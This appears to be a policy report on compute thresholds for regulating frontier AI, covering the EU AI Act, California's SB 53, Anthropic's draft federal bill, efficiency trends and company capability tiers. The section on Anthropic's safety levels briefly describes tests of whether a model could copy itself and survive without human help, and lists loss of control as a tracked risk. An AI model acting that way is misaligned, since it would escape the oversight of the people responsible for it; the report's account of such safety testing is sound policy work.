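Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each veto a delegated act within three months of receiving it, and this period can be extended to six months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The Commission holds that power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

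Governments began asking the Commission to use this power before the rules for general-purpose models applied. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that in January 2025 France wanted a new threshold by 2 August, when those rules took effect. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, argued that 10^25 risked covering less capable models than legislators had intended, and recommended 10^26.

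By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent AI safety advocate, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, also reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

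Bengio's support is notable because he had no start-up industry to protect. A safety advocate may want a higher threshold so that a small regulator can concentrate on the models that matter most. The Act already allows a rebuttal in exceptional cases, so he may have meant something easier to use.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added new compute figures and left the old one unchanged. They treat training compute above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can produce text, speech, images or video. They also suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission evidently still found training compute useful enough to base more rules on it.

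Nine months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing the 10^25 threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The figure was unchanged in August, when the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules.

By then, Parliament and the Council had also passed up a chance to change the threshold themselves. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made 43 numbered changes to the AI Act and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. Its changes skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the threshold in Article 51 stayed the same. The regulation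 did restate the general terms on which the Commission can adopt delegated acts, including those under Article 51(3), which renewed the Commission's authority to change the threshold.

The table compares who can change the figure under each text.

| Text | Compute figure | Who can change it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10^26 | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | State agency, by regulation from 2027 |
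| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | 10^26 | Government, by presidential decree |

### The federal bill and the return of 10^25

The first serious American challenge to the 10^26 threshold came from Anthropic, a company that trains frontier models. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal legislation that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

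The framework says its scope reflects the current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, but it gives no calculation for 10^25. It also says that dangerous models may take less compute over time, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. The $500 million figure is adjusted for inflation, while the compute figure is fixed between reviews. This is an odd choice because prices rise a few percent a year, while the compute used to train leading models has been multiplying.

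*The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic's 2025 proposal, mentioned cutoffs of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending as examples the company had discussed. The 2026 framework raised the revenue cutoff fivefold, to the figure in SB 53, but proposed a compute threshold ten times lower than California's.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, attacked the bill the next day in a post, asking in the heading whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

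David Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that rules starting at 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers that richer companies could absorb more easily, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported. Training a leading model now takes about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

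Sacks's warning about start-ups is sound if the bill relies on compute alone. At Clark's early-2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. But the warning fails if the bill includes the money test in Anthropic's framework, which would exempt nearly all of them. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget could train a model of any size without being covered. With that test in place, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mainly add large companies whose models are behind the frontier. Sacks's word "eventually" is partly justified in either case, since successful start-ups grow, though a company earning half a billion dollars from AI can presumably afford to write a safety report.

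Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly for the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. He defended its risk threshold as "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", but said it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. That threshold is based on harm, not compute, so the money test in the framework is still the best answer to Sacks.

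The harm threshold is another figure that was copied and then used for a different purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In California, that definition mostly determines which risks a large developer has to assess and write about. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft uses the same quantities to determine when the government may block a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is harmless for reporting could be much too high for blocking a model. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, regards the harm figures as a compromise from the start between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them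 higher.

Safety advocates had a different complaint from Sacks's, one more directly related to lock-in. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and never let the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concluded that only Congress could then strengthen the rules. He quoted Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, who said that a law overriding so many others should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Cimino promised to revise the language on state law.

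If a bill like that passed unrevised, it would entrench early choices more than anything the states have done. Illinois legislators can currently try a different definition from California's, and other states can see how it works. With one federal definition and no agency able to adjust the standards around it, Congress would have to find time for every correction.

### Why legislators copied

The best evidence that legislators copied the figures to harmonise their laws, and so spare companies several sets of rules, comes from New York. Legislators there wrote their own definition but then replaced it with California's, giving up two provisions that might have stayed useful for longer. The $100 million floor would have raised the effective threshold as compute became cheaper. The provision on distilled models addressed a known weakness, since distillation can give a small model much of a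 large one's ability for a fraction of the compute.

This resembles Arthur's model, in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. Once California had acted, a different definition in New York would have meant extra legal work for companies and given critics of a patchwork of state laws an example to cite. Illinois then had two states to match. However, three states are a small sample, and they copied from each other within about a year, before anyone had much experience of how the definition worked.

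Money that companies have already spent on compliance is a weaker explanation. They have invested in safety frameworks, testing and incident reporting, but almost nothing in the 10^26 figure itself. A developer knows roughly how much compute it used and can compare the total with a new threshold in minutes. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily before the law required them. Replacing compute with a capability test would take much more work than changing the exponent, because companies and regulators would have to agree on the tests. A new exponent would add little work except for newly covered companies, which would take on the law's duties.

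Legislators may also have feared reopening negotiations. SB 53 followed the veto of an earlier bill, and anyone who proposed a new threshold risked reviving the arguments over everything else in the bill. This fits California's decision to keep the compute figure while reducing the duties and the power to update that figure. It explains Europe less well, because the Commission can change the threshold by itself so that nobody has to renegotiate the Act, and Parliament and the Council reopened much of the Act in 2026 anyway.

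Some people suspect that companies promote thresholds they benefit from. Analysts at Fudan University argue that Anthropic's policy proposals cannot be entirely separated from its commercial interests. David Sacks had made a harsher charge in August, that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". DMVs are the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees.

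Anthropic plainly has interests here, but a rule that exempts small competitors is a poor way to burden them. It would benefit more from one national standard in place of several state laws. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 matters most to companies whose models fall between the two. They want 10^26 in both the United States and Europe, which would keep the usual American figure but raise the European one. Lobbying may therefore have helped 10^26 survive in the United States, but it has so far failed to raise the figure in Europe, even with the support of the EU's two largest member states.

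Legislators may also have copied compute as a measure because it was a good one. Compute is still easy to estimate in advance, and the state laws mostly require transparency, for which a rough filter may be enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Center for Data Innovation, however, finds no strong technical basis for the definitions. These views can both be right, because the case for compute as a measure is much stronger than the case for any particular threshold.

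The numbers under discussion suggest that habit has played a part. The German lobbying paper proposed 10^26 instead of 10^25, taking the American figure from 2023. Anthropic, which wanted a threshold below 10^26, proposed the European figure from the same year, 10^25. A threshold doesn't have to be a power of ten. The European figure was about half of GPT-4's training compute when negotiators agreed on it. Half the training compute of today's leading models would be about 5 × 10^26, which none of the laws or proposals described here uses.

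In the United States, states actively reproduce the figure because each gains by matching the others. Europe looks more like drift. The Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's 10^25 presumption since 2024, and no other government has copied it into a law that the Commission would have to keep in step with. The Commission may have held back because companies value predictable rules, or because a higher threshold would have released some models from oversight just as enforcement was beginning. The European figure is legally the easiest to change, but it has lasted as long as the ones that need a new statute.

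## Does training compute still pick out the models that matter?

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 stayed the same, but developers trained their largest models with several times more compute each year, so more models passed each threshold. Researchers also learned to get the same ability from less compute, so a model below a threshold in 2026 can do things that would have required a model above it in 2023.

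### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments. If that growth continued until 2030, these models could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as when the review came out.

Researchers measure efficiency by how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

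C(t) = C₀ / r^t

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. Suppose some ability would have taken 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the requirement then fell threefold a year. By October 2026 it would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A developer could build a model with that ability and stay below both the American and the European thresholds.

The two trends would require opposite changes to the threshold. The White House set it at about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. To keep it a similar distance above the largest models, officials would have had to raise it to about 6.4 × 10^27 operations by October 2026, even if training compute had grown only fourfold a year. To keep it at the same level of ability, they would have had to cut it to 3.7 × 10^24. The first figure is more than 1,700 times the second, so no single number could have served both purposes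 for long.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

A threefold rate is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold. A study of open models, which anyone can download, found a rate of about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

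Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

A = k ln F + b

where A is ability, F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that is about 6.

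The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply rates of about 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and estimates range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the study's first author, gave a higher best guess of about tenfold a year, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt advanced AI development, looks at how quickly cheaper models reach a level that another model has already reached. Its figure of 60 depends on weights the author chose by judgment.

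| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 operations takes, three years later | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The highest rates become hard to believe over several years. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, the equivalent of a training run that cost $104 million in early 2024 would cost about $500 in early 2027. Even a tenfold annual gain looks strange over a longer period. Ho points out that OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, although the two designs have a lot in common.

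He suspects that most of the gain came from better training data. Another explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency much more in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

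Which explanation is right matters for a compute threshold. If the gains depend on scale, they mostly help companies that already do huge training runs, and dangerous abilities will reach small developers more slowly than the headline rates would imply. If the gains come from data, a small developer benefits as soon as it gets similar data.

### How many models exceed the thresholds?

Most public counts come from Epoch AI's database. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) used it to count around 20 models above the European threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2024, and none above the American threshold of 10^26. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to pass 10^26. By April, there were about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Epoch AI's own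 list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that are probably below it but might not be.

Forecasters expect these numbers to rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run in each year and assumes that smaller runs will keep roughly to the pattern they have followed since 2010. Kumar and Manning instead project the total compute available for training and divide it among models of different sizes.

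| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 20 | none | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030 (forecast) | not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

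The ranges from Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive investment scenario. Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator will oversee, because some Chinese models will never reach the European market and Epoch AI counts a base model and all its fine-tuned versions as one. Both forecasts also draw on a database of notable models, which misses many less prominent ones.

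Most of the growth comes from the threshold falling behind the frontier, because the number of models near the frontier is much steadier. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run from 2025 through 2028. The number of companies also grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and, as Clark had guessed, Mistral. Coverage will therefore grow more slowly under a law like SB 53, whose first test is whether a developer has ever passed the threshold, than under one that classifies each model separately.

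The individual estimates are rough. When a company doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known totals, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is enough to put many models on the wrong side of 10^25. The list is also a poor test of whether compute predicts ability, because some of its compute figures were inferred from benchmark scores.

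### Getting more ability from less training compute

Reinforcement learning has done the most to disrupt the old relationship between training compute and capability. Developers now use it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks, and many models learn this way to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes these reasoning models as an advance as big as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks.

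GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage and started from a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

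SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation of reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model by the same amount as an operation of pre-training. Heim and Koessler preferred not to count this compute, but they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant gain in performance, of about 2%, once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, and recommended counting fine-tuning above 15%. If it weren't counted, a developer could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, add 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, and claim to be under 10^26.

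Developers can also use computation when someone runs the model, which is called inference compute. A model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. It would still fall below the threshold, because neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU AI Act addresses inference, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*.

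This trade makes every answer more expensive, so it suits a company with millions of customers less well than someone who needs a few very good answers, as a person planning an attack might.

Distillation saves compute by training a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which reflect much of the teacher's own training. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT while using 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to tenfold, as can two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, which use an existing model to speed up a new model's reinforcement learning. They suggest that regulators account for this reduction when they add up a student's compute.

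Recital 111 of the EU AI Act deals with part of the problem by including the generation of synthetic data in the training total. It is less clear how much of a teacher model's own training should count. If the teacher and student belong to the same company, that company has probably passed the threshold anyway. The question is harder when a small company distills someone else's model.

A developer can also add parameters to a finished model and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates to a model that would otherwise take 10^26 operations to train.

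| Method | Estimated saving | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging an existing model | 20 to 76% | 2.4 to 8 × 10^25 |
| Distillation and similar reuse | up to 10-fold | 10^25 |
| 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute | about 100-fold | 10^24 |
| 100,000 to 1 million times the inference compute, for math and code | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 10^22 to 10^23 |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the savings are approximate because the experiments behind these numbers had other purposes. Multiplying the savings by the yearly gains in efficiency would count some of the same methods twice.

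### How much compute do leading models use?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Days earlier, David Sacks had said that leading models used about 10^27. Each man's figure suited his side in the dispute over Anthropic's federal bill, since a threshold of 10^25 looks sensible if strong models take fewer than 10^26 operations and outdated if they take 10^27.

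Both statements can be true. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and "most" may leave out the largest. Sacks's figure is plausible for the industry's biggest training runs, but it may fit only those. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26, trained Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025, though the trend isn't enough to establish the total for any particular model.

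McCandlish's statement is better evidence about Claude than outsiders' guesses, because he was in a position to know. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but labeled the figure speculative.

The significance of McCandlish's statement depends on whether Anthropic's strongest models are among those below 10^26 operations. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. If a model at that level took less than 10^26 operations to train, the American threshold no longer separates frontier models from the rest. The statement is much less surprising if only the smaller Claude models fell below the threshold.

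Neither man's figure establishes how closely training compute corresponds to danger. To find out, researchers would need to calculate compute the same way for every leading model and compare it with each model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. Currently, one company's total might include reinforcement learning and synthetic data while another's leaves them out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

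Under SB 53, one training run above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duty to publish facts about a new model at release applies only to models that are themselves above the threshold. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside that duty. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the public may lose little for now, but a less forthcoming company could use the same gap to withhold those facts.

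### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of Sara Hooker's case against compute thresholds, mainly argues that more training compute doesn't reliably make models more capable, and that greater capability doesn't reliably make them riskier.

To support the claim about ability, Cohere notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a system that could recognize cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many parameters. Risk depends heavily on a model's training data, where people use it and what safeguards its developer added. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with medical thresholds for low birth weight, where doctors have good evidence linking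 the measurement to harm.

The comparison with Falcon is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, a fifth as much. That is still an impressive saving for models released seven months apart, but both were well below 10^25, so neither threshold would have misclassified them. Cohere was also mistaken in suggesting that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, since GPT-4 was probably above the European one before the EU adopted it.

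Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for. A crude measure is acceptable as a first filter because it triggers only light or reversible duties, while more burdensome safeguards wait for better evidence. Similarly, American environmental officials carry out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level.

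Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a cheap filter for deciding which models to test, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford and many start-ups could not. The article describes the filter as a way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, presumably in the biggest models, and sets aside the question of what to do once smaller models have the same ability.

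The evidence for Hooker's side has grown stronger since that exchange. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. It scored 2.47 on Ho and colleagues' scale, well above GPT-4 at 1.60 and also above GPT-4.5, which probably took about 6 × 10^25 operations. This time the stronger model, o4-mini, is probably below the European threshold, while GPT-4.5 is probably above it. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but reasoning models weakened it within about a year.

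Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a filter requires only that few dangerous models come from developers who never pass the threshold. o4-mini is not a counterexample, because OpenAI had passed the threshold years before. Hooker was right that compute would become a worse guide to individual models, but regulators could still use it to decide where to look first, as Heim and Koessler argued.

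### Which uses survive?

Compute thresholds remain useful for finding the main developers. The companies with the strongest models generally also do some of the largest training runs, so a regulator who looks for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations will find most of them. Once a company passes the threshold, its smaller models need attention too.

Training compute's usefulness for picking out the models that matter depends on large training runs remaining a bottleneck. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators have implicitly relied on there being a few leading companies, and that many more could compete if progress came from reasoning instead of size. Caputo cited reports that progress from pre-training was stalling, partly for lack of training text. The largest runs have kept growing, which makes the problem less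 urgent, but the success of small reasoning models suggests that he was right to worry.

Thresholds can also still spare small developers from rules meant for large ones, but only for a limited time. Heim and Koessler note that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so smaller and smaller companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations. The exemption is also safe only while models below the threshold are fairly harmless. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the European threshold of 10^25 operations could match a 10^26 model from about two years earlier.

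Compute works much less well for classifying individual models, which is how the EU AI Act's presumption uses it. The 10^25 threshold covers Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model that is now far behind, and probably misses the stronger o4-mini. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude many of the outdated models but miss more of the small, strong ones.

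A ban on training above a certain amount of compute would be the hardest use to sustain. One dangerous model trained below the limit could defeat its purpose, while a reporting rule can still work if it misses a few models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds that governments enforcing such a ban through an international agreement would have to keep lowering the limit as efficiency improved, monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and restrict research into better methods. He writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

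## How did companies come to sort risk into capability tiers, and how have the tiers changed?

The leading developers use capability tiers instead of compute to decide which models are dangerous and what precautions they need. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three schemes between September 2023 and May 2024, and governments then built on them. The companies have since revised their tiers repeatedly, while the compute thresholds have not changed.

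### A scheme borrowed from biology labs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, the same day Alstott suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. These run from level 1, where students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, to level 4, where researchers studying viruses like Ebola wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets.

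ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed its own Claude 2 in ASL-2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that an AI would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

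Anthropic admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that biologists have studied, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Another difference is that a laboratory tries to keep its organisms inside, while Anthropic sells access to its models. Anthropic therefore needed containment measures, mainly against theft of the model's parameters, and separate deployment measures against misuse by customers.

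The levels mattered because Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

To avoid training past a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts training compute for better methods. It also aimed to set the tests' warning level low enough that a model would reach it with about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just under the warning level would then be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, before the roughly sixfold increase that would make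 it dangerous.

Much of the thinking behind the framework came from outside Anthropic, which credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

### One threshold in three versions

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed "critical capability levels" instead of overall levels. Each described one dangerous ability in autonomy, biology, cyberattacks or AI research.

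All three covered help with biological weapons.

| | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | ASL-3 | High | Bio amateur enablement, level 1 |
| Ability | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Lets someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert create a new one | Significantly helps a non-expert develop known threats |
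| Compared with | Search engines and textbooks | Existing resources such as the internet | Other means |
| New tests after effective compute grows | 4-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| If a model reaches it | Strong security before further training; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help | No release unless safeguards reduce the risk to medium | The company draws up a response plan |

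The three versions are worded similarly but would not always apply to the same models. OpenAI's level covered both helping a beginner make a known weapon and helping an expert make a new one, while Google DeepMind had separate levels for these. Anthropic's threshold did not specify a kind of user, though the company expected terrorists and other non-state groups to benefit first.

The tier definitions also rely on words like "substantially" and "significantly", which none of the companies defined with a number. A model that raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2% would double that chance, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the help was significant, and the company that built the model would decide. Anthropic planned to inform that decision by having specialists spend many dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model, and perhaps by comparing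 people who had the model with people who did not.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differed on whether to count safeguards when assessing a model's risk. Anthropic applied its threshold to a model's underlying knowledge and ignored any training to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could probably undo that training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. It tested the safeguards separately before release. OpenAI scored each model with and without safeguards, and used the score with safeguards to decide whether to release it. Under both schemes, a model could therefore be dangerous enough to need protection against theft and still be approved for sale.

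### How governments adopted the tiers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

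The extreme case in the Seoul text, which 16 companies signed, restated Anthropic's pause commitment. But the text let companies choose whether to base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the context in which people would use the model, or a mixture.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. For four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, though they can add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company always has to state which further capabilities would concern it. The Code does not specify the thresholds between tiers.

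SB 53 is looser. It requires large frontier developers to explain how they set and assess capability thresholds, which may have several tiers. Developers must review their frameworks every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is convincing for SB 53, which requires large developers to do roughly what several were already doing, but less so for the AI Act, because negotiators settled its main terms ten days before OpenAI published its framework. The EU's Code of Practice is a better example, since experts drafted it after all three company frameworks were public.

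The companies' short list of dangers spread along with the tiers.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or loss of control | Automated AI research | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a guess about ASL-4 | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of autonomy | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
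| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate risk | Yes |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had concentrated on the dangers it thought would arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. This was sensible for a first policy, but it meant that the list of dangers partly reflected what people could measure. A serious danger that was hard to test for, such as a slow loss of human control over institutions, was unlikely to be included. By 2025, governments were using much the same list to describe what an AI catastrophe might look like.

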